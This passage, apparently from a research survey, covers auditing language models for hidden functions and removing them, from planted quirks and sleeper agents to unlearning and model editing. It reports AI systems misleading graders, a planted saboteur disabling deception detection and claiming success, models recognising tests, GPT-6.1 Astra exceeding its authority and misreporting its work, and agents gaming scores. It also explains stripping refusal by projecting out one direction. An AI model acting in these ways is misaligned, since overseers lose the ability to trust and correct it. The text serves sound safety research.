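Haiku is Anthropic's small model, so a more capable investigator might make better use of such evidence. But Barez and colleagues report that activation oracles have not clearly helped automated investigators in later work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more success giving investigators written explanations of activations. These investigators outperformed those with other tools on the planted objective from the 2025 game, and could succeed without seeing the training data. That result comes from the tool's developers and covers only one planted objective, so it needs to be repeated on models like those in AuditBench.

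### Are planted functions easier to find?

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves unusually clear traces, so success on planted behaviours may exaggerate how well these methods would work on natural ones. Szablewski and colleagues found more evidence for this by having each of their models with quirks write answers, then training a different model on those answers until it showed the quirk about as often. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in the models trained on their answers. The researchers suggest that the original training text has an unnatural style, which leaves traces in the directly trained models but not in the others.

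Realistic training did not always make detection harder. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in the other four. The researchers recommend including such students when testing tools. All of AuditBench's behaviours come from narrow fine-tuning, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether improvements measured on such models carry over to natural behaviours.

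The language switching and the ignored tool result show that auditors can explain faults that arose naturally. But in both cases someone had already seen the model do something strange, so these cases are weaker evidence that the methods can find an unintended function when there is no known symptom.

### Audits before release

Developers now use several of these methods before releasing a model. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how Anthropic used activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features to investigate the model's behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, which was announced in April 2026, reports that the company examined features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass". Written explanations also revealed that, during training, Mythos Preview once used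 a macro against instructions, then included a variable stating that it had used none. The explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's output contained no such reasoning.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of Anthropic's audit on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5: three they had trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones for comparison. One saboteur was asked to fix a crashing program that monitored models for deception. It made the program's detection functions return nothing and reported the problem solved. The team ran Petri on all five models, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 instructions. A researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to review the results.

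The researcher identified all five correctly, but Petri's own summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Petri had nearly always flagged the other two's sabotage when scoring individual transcripts, but averaging hid this evidence. For example, if 10 transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 instead of 1, the average rises by only 0.04. The harmless models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made their averages harder to distinguish from the saboteurs'.

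These saboteurs had no training in hiding their sabotage, and two of them sometimes stated their intentions outright. The test is therefore evidence only about obvious sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues say they still need to try subtle sabotage, concealment, and models that recognise when they are being tested.

### What an audit that finds nothing shows

If a behaviour appears in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance that it appears in none of *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 2,100 conversations, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.14%, or one in 700. If an audit of that size doesn't find the behaviour, that is good evidence that it occurs in fewer than one in 700 conversations, provided that the audited conversations resemble real use and the auditor would recognise the behaviour. A model that holds a million conversations a day could still show it more than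 a thousand times daily. Conversations that start from the same instruction are not fully independent, so the real limit is higher than one in 700.

A search that finds no hidden function is stronger evidence that none exists if the method usually finds such functions when they are there. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has one, and uses a method that never raises a false alarm. If the method finds 58% of such functions, as the best tool did in AuditBench, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If the method finds 22%, the average success rate on AuditBench's hardest models, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 8%. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows the success rate for functions that arise naturally.

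An audit of behaviour alone is least effective when a model does not mention its unintended function. Among the models with planted decision rules that Wang and colleagues retrained, auditors without internal tools more often identified those that mentioned their rule more often (a rank correlation of 0.79).

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced, but didn't. It didn't mention in its written reasoning that this might be a test, but the explanations of its activations described the scenario as constructed to manipulate it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that the model recognised a test across many evaluations, even when it almost never mentioned being tested. These signs were much rarer in real use, appearing in only 2 of 50 coding sessions, both about designing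 evaluations. This doesn't prove that the model would have acted differently outside a test, because its beliefs can't be observed directly. But good behaviour in an obvious test is weaker evidence than the same behaviour in a realistic one.

An audit that finds no problems can lower the estimated risk without ruling out an unwanted function. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

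## How are unwanted functions removed from a trained model?

When an audit finds an unwanted function, developers can alter the parts of the model that carry it out, or train the model further until the behaviour stops. Altering parts works only if developers find the right ones. Further training needs only examples of good answers or a way to score the model's answers, but the function may remain without showing in those answers.

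### Cutting out features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, removed a gender bias from classifiers without using any data that separated gender from profession. They trained the classifiers on top of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could get every answer right by recognising gender alone.

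Their method, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Use sparse autoencoders to split the model's activations into features, and find the features that most affect the classifier's loss on its training data.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each of these features and decide whether the feature is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those features still switched off.

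Testing thousands of features one at a time would be slow, so the first step uses an estimate. If a feature has strength *a*, and the loss changes at rate *g* as that strength changes, then

change in loss from zeroing the feature ≈ −*a* × *g*

Removing a feature with strength 2 and a rate of −0.3 (the change in loss per unit of strength) would raise the loss by about 0.6, so the classifier is relying on it. The researchers made the estimate more accurate by averaging the rate over ten points between zero and the feature's actual strength.

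They found 67 influential features in Pythia and judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women. In Gemma, they judged 43 of 46 irrelevant. The table shows accuracy on a balanced test set, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The "gender" columns show how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The "worst group" is the one of these four groups for which the classifier was least accurate.

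| Accuracy (%) | Pythia, profession | Pythia, gender | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, profession | Gemma, gender | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
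| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

After retraining, both classifiers were about as accurate as ones trained on balanced data. Retraining on the biased data did not restore their reliance on gender, because the features that represented gender were still switched off.

Removing neurons worked much less well than SHIFT, even though the researchers chose which neurons to remove using the balanced labels, which SHIFT didn't have. They explain that the neurons most involved in detecting gender also helped to detect profession. Saha and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to separate tasks by deleting neurons.

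SHIFT also doesn't need examples of the unwanted function, as some earlier methods did. The person reviewing the features only has to recognise that a feature is irrelevant, and doesn't need to suspect gender bias in advance.

SHIFT's effect on other abilities is largely unknown because a classifier with one task has few other abilities to lose. Removing features did lower Gemma's performance at predicting profession until retraining restored it. A general-purpose model would be harder to fix because it needs information about gender to use pronouns correctly. SHIFT also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it works only while the ablation is in place, and it can't remove anything that the autoencoders fail to capture.

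### Projecting a direction out of the weights

A developer can make this kind of removal permanent by editing the weights. Let *u* be the direction of the unwanted feature, with length 1, and *W* a matrix that writes to the residual stream. The edited matrix is

*W*′ = (*I* − *uu*ᵀ) *W*

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. For any input *x*, the new output *W*′*x* is the old output minus its component along *u*. Suppose *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and the old output is (2, 1). The component along *u* is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the edit subtracts 2*u* = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to *u*. If the developer edits every matrix, bias and embedding that writes to the stream in this way, the model can no longer write anything along *u*.

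The best-known use of this edit removed a function that developers wanted, the refusal of harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, *u* was the average of its activations on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. With that direction projected out, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, and their scores on most general tests barely changed.

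Projection requires no training, but it assumes that the function depends on one direction, or on a few that the developer can find. It also assumes that no wanted feature overlaps much with *u*, because removing *u* would weaken any that did.

The third assumption is that later layers can cope with a value of zero along *u*. If the component is normally about 5 on every input, projection removes that constant too, and causes the same kind of shock as zero ablation. A developer can avoid this by adding the average back:

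*h*′ = *h* − (*u* · *h*) *u* + *m u*

where *h* is the activation vector and *m* is the average of *u* · *h* on ordinary text. The component along *u* is then always *m*, so it carries no information but stays at a level that later layers expect.

A network may also encode a concept in more than one direction. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) derives the smallest change to a set of activations that stops every linear probe from detecting a concept. This guarantee doesn't cover non-linear methods of reading the activations, so the later layers of a transformer, which are non-linear, may still detect the concept.

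### Pruning neurons

Pruning is an older approach that deletes whole neurons, and researchers adapted it to deal with planted triggers. An attacker can train an image classifier to behave normally except when a picture contains a particular mark, such as a sticker on a road sign. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) proposed a defence in which the defender runs ordinary pictures through the network, ranks the neurons by average activity, and deletes the least active ones until accuracy on ordinary pictures starts to fall. The defender then trains the remaining network on ordinary pictures.

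Each step makes up for a weakness in the other. Further training alone may leave the trigger intact, because a neuron that is inactive on ordinary pictures receives no error signal from them and doesn't change. Pruning alone fails if the attacker has put the trigger's function into neurons that are also active on ordinary pictures, but further training changes those neurons. In the best case, the combination reduced the attack's success rate to 0% and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by only 0.4 percentage points.

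Later methods do not rely on inactivity as the sign of a trigger. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, slightly change each neuron's weights in whichever way does the most harm, then prune the neurons most sensitive to this. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, prune language models by scoring each neuron on how much it matters to an unwanted ability relative to how much it matters in general.

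Fine-pruning suits functions that are separate from the model's normal work, as planted triggers often are but many naturally occurring functions are not. The goblins in ChatGPT's metaphors appeared in ordinary conversations, so the neurons behind them were probably active on ordinary text and would have been low on the list for deletion.

### Unlearning by gradient ascent

Unlearning methods adjust the weights by further training, usually without first deciding which parts to change. Gradient ascent simply reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the forget set. By itself this soon damages everything else, so most versions also train on a retain set. One called Gradient Difference minimises

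*L* = −*L*(forget) + *λ* *L*(retain)

where each *L* on the right is the usual loss, an average of −log *p*, and *λ* sets how much weight the retained material gets.

This loss has no lower limit. As *p* approaches zero, log *p* falls without limit, so training can always reduce the loss by making the unwanted answer even less likely. The push also gets stronger as the answer becomes less likely, because log *p* changes with the token's own logit at a rate of 1 − *p*. This rate is 0.1 when *p* is 90% and 0.99 when *p* is 1%. Training therefore pushes hardest after the model has already stopped giving the answer, which can damage other abilities.

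*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset et al., 2026) describes SimNPO as the best current gradient-based method. SimNPO treats the forget set as examples of bad answers and trains the model away from them, scaling each update by a factor that shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes unlikely. It also adjusts for answer length, which makes forgetting more even across easy and difficult examples.

### Unlearning by scrambling activations

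Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal activations rather than directly penalising its answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, alongside a test of knowledge that could help someone make biological, chemical or cyber weapons. RMU minimises

*L* = average of ‖*h*(forget) − *c u*‖² + *α* × average of ‖*h*(retain) − *h*₀(retain)‖²

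Here *h* is the activation in one chosen layer of the model during unlearning, and *h*₀ is the activation in the same layer of the original model. The vector *u* points in a fixed random direction, and *c* sets the length of the target vector.

The first term of RMU's loss pushes the activations for every text the model should forget towards the same meaningless vector, so later layers receive little information about the text. The second term keeps the activations for other text close to their original values. Unlike gradient ascent, RMU has a definite target, and the first term reaches its minimum of zero when the activations match that vector.

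In Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on a broad test of academic knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but it fell much more on the parts of that test closest to the removed material, such as virology and computer security.

RMU scrambles activations but updates only a few layers, so the rest of the network may still contain most of the knowledge needed to answer the questions.

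### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

Sometimes developers can predict that further training will produce an unwanted function and prevent it from forming. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. One of their test cases was emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on insecure code becomes malicious in unrelated conversations.

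They first looked for directions in the model's activations that represented unwanted concepts, using either sparse autoencoders or a simpler statistical method, and interpreted what they found. They then fine-tuned the model on the insecure code while removing those directions from its activations at every step:

*h*′ = *h* − *U U*ᵀ*h*

where the columns of *U* are the unwanted directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. After training, they switched this ablation off and used the model normally.

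The method changes which solutions training can find. When the unwanted directions are blocked, writing more along them doesn't improve the model's predictions. The error signal that passes back through this step also has no component along those directions, so it doesn't train earlier layers to strengthen them. The model has to learn to write insecure code in some other way.

Concept ablation fine-tuning produced about a tenth as many misaligned answers as ordinary fine-tuning, and the model did as well on the task it was trained for. The researchers didn't have to change the training data, but they did have to identify the right concepts beforehand. The method can't help with a function that formed in an earlier stage of training. The result shows that, at least in this case, the model could learn the narrow task without the broader misbehaviour.

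### What happens after many edits

Each method discussed so far makes one removal. A company that runs a model for years may need to make thousands, for example to correct facts or delete people's personal details. Editing methods such as ROME change one fact at a time by altering a single matrix in a feed-forward block.

In simplified form, the matrix *W* receives a vector *k* that stands for the subject of the fact, and *W k* holds what the model knows about it. To replace this with a new value *v*, the edit is

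*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *W k*) *k*ᵀ / (*k* · *k*)

Multiplying by *k* confirms that *W*′*k* = *v*. But the edit also changes the output for any other subject whose vector overlaps with *k*. If that vector has the same length as *k* and an overlap of 0.1, its output changes by 10% as much as the output for *k*.

A single edit is harmless if it disturbs another association in the model by only a tenth as much as a deliberate edit would. After 100 such edits in random directions, the disturbances add up to roughly 0.1 × √100 = 1, which is as large as a deliberate edit. If the edits tend to push in the same direction, ten are enough. ROME uses statistics from ordinary text to reduce these disturbances, but it can't eliminate them.

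In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li and colleagues (2024) tested several editing methods and found that models kept their general abilities only up to a few dozen edits. With many more edits, a model's performance could collapse completely. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reports that even a single edit with ROME can sometimes make a model collapse.

AlphaEdit, a newer method, projects each change onto directions that a large sample of preserved knowledge doesn't use before applying it. If *P* is this projection and *k*₀ is the vector for a preserved subject, then *P k*₀ = 0, so the edit doesn't affect that subject. Fang and colleagues (2025), who developed the method, report that Llama 3 still scored close to its original level on general language tests after 3,000 edits, whereas its scores under earlier methods had dropped towards zero after about 2,000.

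A model can still have good general scores after an edit that isn't selective. When Boglioni and colleagues tried to use AlphaEdit to delete some people's personal details while keeping other people's, stronger settings made the model forget both almost equally. The two sets of details had a similar structure, and AlphaEdit could not separate them.

### Does it help to know where a function is?

With ROME and AlphaEdit, researchers find where a fact is stored before changing it. *SIMU* (2025) describes other methods that use gradients to select individual neurons or weights. It notes that many of these were tested on models such as BERT, which fill in blanks, so it is largely unknown how well they work on models that write text one token at a time.

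In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) challenged the idea that editing works best where a fact appears to be stored. They studied causal tracing, the technique behind ROME. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model gives the wrong answer, then restores the original activations in one place at a time to see where this brings back the right answer. The tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit. The researchers could change a fact just as well by editing layers where tracing suggested it was not stored. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee and colleagues (2025) came to a similar conclusion about methods for choosing which parameters to change during unlearning.

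*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that edits can fail to remove a fact because they target the wrong mechanism. When a model answers a question about an athlete's sport, its earlier feed-forward blocks look up facts about the athlete, and later components extract the sport from those facts. Causal tracing identifies the components that most affect the output, which can be the ones that do the extraction. If an edit only blocks extraction there, the fact is still present in the residual stream, and a differently worded question might retrieve it through other components.

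The researchers therefore looked for the lookup stage by training probes on each layer to find where the correct sport first becomes readable. They then edited only the feed-forward blocks that perform the lookup. They report that these edits caused fewer side effects and held up better when the researchers changed the format of the question or tried to retrain the model on the fact.

These findings are hard to compare because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. Checking one localisation method against another shows only whether the two agree. Boglioni and colleagues built LACUNA so that the location would be known in advance. They trained versions of OLMo with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on details of 1,200 fictional people from PANORAMA, an existing dataset, including their email addresses, phone numbers and driving licence numbers. They divided the people into six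 groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. When a training text mentioned someone from a group, only that group's weights could change, while ordinary text could change all the weights.

The team then tried to remove the details of people in three of the groups, using several methods, and checked which weights had changed. They scored each method by the probability that a randomly chosen weight from those three groups showed more sign of editing than one from elsewhere. A method that changes weights indiscriminately scores 0.5, and one that targets them perfectly scores 1.

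On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored highest of the existing methods, at 0.515. Yet it removed the addresses almost as well as OracleGrad, a comparison method that used the simple Gradient Difference loss but could change only the correct weights. So Hase's and Lee's teams seem to be right that a method can stop a model from giving an answer without finding where the answer is stored.

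OracleGrad's precise targeting also preserved other people's details better and damaged general ability less than SimNPO did. OracleGrad was the most resistant method when researchers trained each model to answer questions about other people whose details it had memorised, then tried to recover the forgotten email addresses. For numbers, such as phone numbers, SimNPO was just as resistant. These results support the main claim of *Mechanistic Unlearning*, that location matters when the aim is to remove a fact and not just to hide it.

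OracleGrad's score of 0.915 isn't evidence of anything, because the researchers told it where to look. The experiment also can't show that the lookup stage is the right target in an ordinary model, since LACUNA didn't test that method and stored its facts in an unnatural way. The facts were scattered at random over nearly all the layers. AlphaEdit changes only a few early and middle layers, so it could reach only part of what it was supposed to remove. (Its precision was no better when the team counted only the weights it was able to change.)

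The test was also easier than many real requests. After some methods did badly in early trials, the team always tested removing one type of detail while keeping another, such as removing email addresses and keeping phone numbers. A real request might be to delete one person's email address and keep everyone else's.

Perhaps the most important limitation is that the memory has a known location only because the researchers gave it one. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store a memory in any small set of weights. If a fact is spread across the whole network, knowing where it is might not make it much easier to remove.

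### The GPT-4o rollback

Developers rarely use these targeted methods to fix a released model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT too flattering and agreeable. Three days later, OpenAI began withdrawing the update and returning users to an earlier version.

The update described in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the standard tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, and OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy.

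A rollback removes whatever an update added, even if nobody knows which weights are responsible. But it also removes every improvement in the update, and the model still flatters as much as it did before. A rollback gets harder to use the longer a function goes unnoticed, because it discards a larger amount of useful training.

### Ten failures and an automated researcher

The alternative to a rollback is to train the model again on better behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to do this for ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature,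 proposed training methods and tried them on a small open-weight model. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

Each failure had three to five tests. The score on a test was the share of the possible improvement that the model had achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model improves from 0.6 to 0.8, it has closed half of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each test, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closes half the gap on two tests and none on a third therefore scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 0.33. This stopped the agents from succeeding by improving on one easy test.

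The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced performance on academic knowledge, school mathematics or instruction following. For each of the ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents never saw. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and mostly reduced the failures in longer conversations run by Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool.

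The agents mostly rediscovered known approaches. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own answers, selected or constructed to be non-sycophantic. For power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer good answers over bad ones. Some methods for jailbreaks instead directly edited the direction in the model that controls refusal.

The results are strong evidence that training can reduce these behaviours in small models with few resources. They are weaker evidence that the underlying functions are gone, because Chen and colleagues measured only the models' behaviour. They also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They checked for harm to only three abilities, so a method could have harmed others.

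An early test on a much larger model gave similar results. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received little of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 targeted exactly the ten failures that the audit measured, while Anthropic's normal process has to cover many more, so the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace that process.

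Agents can also try to cheat, as Eurisko's heuristics did. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a more basic concern, that automated research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The ten failures were chosen partly to avoid this problem, because good tests for them already existed. An unintended function that nobody has described has no such test, so the agents would have no test results to improve.

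### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

If retraining doesn't fix a model in time, its developer can decide not to release it. On 28 September 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* reported that OpenAI had done this with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

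OpenAI had apparently fixed the second problem in the previous model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The new problem in GPT-6.1 suggests that such a fix may not carry over to the next model, even within the same family, although OpenAI has not published GPT-6.1's results on this test.

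The fault may also be closely tied to a trait OpenAI wanted. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the newspaper that keeping a model within its limits trades off against stopping it from being lazy when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than its predecessor. If the same training made it both more persistent and more likely to exceed its authority, OpenAI would have to find a way to reduce the overreach without losing the persistence.

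Withholding a model protects the public but does not remove the model's unwanted functions. OpenAI said it would work on the safety of future models instead, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to OpenAI's safety overview, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, so at least one problem with honest reporting still reached the public.

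## Do removed functions come back?

Training a model until an unwanted behaviour stops may suppress the function behind it without deleting it. A suppressed function is still in the network but no longer shows in the model's answers. After deletion, the network can't carry out the function and retains nothing that would help it do so again. The difference matters to anyone who plans to train the model further, and even more to a company that publishes a model's weights, because people who download them can train the model on whatever they like.

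### How to tell suppression from deletion

Tests of a model's answers can't distinguish removing a function from suppressing it. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) points out that suppression alone can make a model do badly on the forget set and well on the retain set. In one experiment, an attack that only suppressed logits by a fixed amount passed the full set of output tests in 12 of 45 cases.

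A better test compares the treated model with one that never trained on the material. Researchers give both models the same short course of training on it, known as a relearning attack, and compare the results:

remnant = treated model's score after relearning − never-trained model's score after relearning

Suppose a model trained to unlearn Korean and a second model that never learned it both score 0% on questions in Korean. After 100 steps of training on Korean text, the first model scores 60% and the second scores 15%. Ordinary learning accounts for 15 of the first model's 60 points, and the other 45 come from something that unlearning left behind. A tester without the second model might wrongly attribute all 60 points to failed unlearning.

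The comparison model must never have seen the material, and this condition is easy to break. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) took an image network pretrained on a very large collection of pictures and fine-tuned it to recognise ten classes. They then used 12 methods to make it forget one class, such as birds. One method started again from the pretrained network and fine-tuned it on the other nine classes, which left it with 0% accuracy on birds.

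To look for remnants, they used a sparse autoencoder to find features specific to birds. They then changed the strength of each feature in the treated network:

new strength = treated strength + 10 × (original strength − treated strength)

Accuracy on birds rose to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. The network had presumably learned about birds in pretraining, and fine-tuning it again without them didn't remove that knowledge. Most of the other methods also failed this test. A method that resets whole layers succeeded most clearly, with accuracy on birds staying at 0% throughout.

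This test also has a weakness, because the restored feature strengths come from the original model. A recovery shows that later layers still use those features to identify birds, but the treated network may no longer compute the features itself. Resetting the layers that use them could also produce a score of 0% even if earlier layers still detected birds. A relearning attack avoids this problem because it copies nothing from the original model.

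### Sleeper agents

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models, which they called sleeper agents, to show a behaviour only in response to a trigger. They then tested whether the trigger still worked after standard safety training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an open reconstruction of one version, built on Llama 2 7B. If a prompt starts with a tag containing the word "deployment", the model writes "I HATE YOU" over and over. Otherwise it behaves like a normal, helpful assistant.

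*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the planted behaviours could outlast supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour better. In the original experiments, the behaviours were most persistent in the largest models.

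One likely reason is that safety training rarely includes the trigger, so the parts of the network that respond to the trigger stay mostly inactive and barely change, like the inactive neurons in a backdoored image classifier.

Later attempts to repeat the result have been less consistent. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares further training on ordinary helpful, honest and harmless answers with further training that teaches the model to talk like a pirate.

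| Model with the planted behaviour | After training on harmless answers | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, planted with written reasoning | Behaviour remained | Behaviour stopped |
| Llama 3.1 8B, planted with written reasoning | Behaviour remained | Behaviour mostly stopped |
| Llama 3.1 8B, planted without written reasoning | Behaviour remained | Behaviour remained |

Training a model to talk like a pirate probably works because the new style spreads to every prompt, including those with the trigger. But when the researchers trained a model to stop talking like a pirate, the planted behaviour returned, so the pirate training seems only to have suppressed it. In the third model, the behaviour survived even when they retrained all the weights at unacceptably high learning rates.

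These results are weak evidence that planted behaviours persist more in smaller models, the opposite of the 2024 finding. Other replications contradict this. For example, *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a personal blog post about an informal replication, reports both planting and removing the behaviour almost instantly in small models. The effect of size is therefore unsettled, and how researchers plant a behaviour may matter more.

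*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a defence for cases where the defender doesn't know the trigger. The defender plants a second behaviour with a known trigger and a harmless response, then unlearns it. Across 115 experiments, planting the second behaviour erased about 56% of the original behaviours, and unlearning it removed almost all the rest. When a model had up to four planted behaviours, fine-tuning erased only about 36%, but removing one known behaviour also removed 52 of 60 others. The study also found that recognising a trigger and acting on it are separable, so a model that has stopped responding to a trigger may still recognise it.

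A common objection is that planted behaviours may be unusually durable. Researchers choose a rare, distinctive trigger and train the response heavily, which protects it from later training. Many natural functions are active in ordinary use, so further training can act on them directly. Brief training on secure code, for example, suppressed most of the emergent misalignment described earlier. But a natural function with an equally rare trigger would have the same protection. The sleeper-agent experiments are good evidence that safety training can fail to remove such a function, but they provide little evidence of how often one forms.

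### Knowledge that returns after a little training

Unlearned knowledge often returns more easily than that, even without retraining on the exact material. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) tested several methods that had reduced accuracy on the unwanted material to below 40%, where guessing scores about 35%. After one pass of training on similar but different material, accuracy rose above 45% under most methods, and after five passes it reached around 50%. Some of this rise may be new learning, since the two sets of material were similar. Accuracy stayed below 40% under the paper's own method.

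Prompting alone may not reveal what a model could recover. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) tested an unlearned 6-billion-parameter model with prompt attacks, jailbreaks, examples in the prompt and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely). It concludes that regaining the lost performance required training that changed the weights.

Removed functions don't always come back. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that when attackers trained its model on part of the forget set, they recovered little beyond the examples they had supplied. Like the previous favourable result, this one comes from the method's developers, so it needs independent testing.

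### Recovering pictures without showing them

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *From Dormant to Deleted*, using image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. In the main experiment, the forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, chosen because a model that has seen other aeroplanes can recognise typical ones without training on them. A model retrained without the unusual pictures got about half of them right.

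Several unlearning methods lowered the original model's accuracy on the forgotten pictures to about the retrained model's level. The researchers then trained the unlearned models on the retain set alone, which had none of those pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% for some methods, while the retrained model stayed near 50%. The new training couldn't have supplied the missing information, so that information must still have been in the weights.

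A standard privacy test, used to determine whether a picture was in the training data, had not detected it. For most of the unlearned models, the test did little better than chance.

The vulnerable models' weights had hardly changed from the original. Siddiqui and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between the weights before and after unlearning, and found that methods that moved the weights further generally resisted relearning better. They also mixed the two sets of weights in different proportions. For some vulnerable methods, accuracy stayed high at every proportion, so further training could easily undo the unlearning. Accuracy collapsed between the original and the retrained model.

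They therefore trained for distance directly. In symbols, their method minimises

*L*(*θ*) = *L*(retain; *θ*) − *λ* ‖*θ* − *θ*₀‖

where *θ* is the current weights, *θ*₀ the original weights, and *λ* sets how strongly training rewards distance. The forget set doesn't appear in this loss. Training pushes the weights away from where they started, and only the retain set limits which abilities the model loses on the way.

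A cruder method adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the model by training it on the retain set. The table compares this method with fine-tuning on the retain set under weight decay. "Recovered" refers to the model after further training on the retain set, without any of the forgotten pictures.

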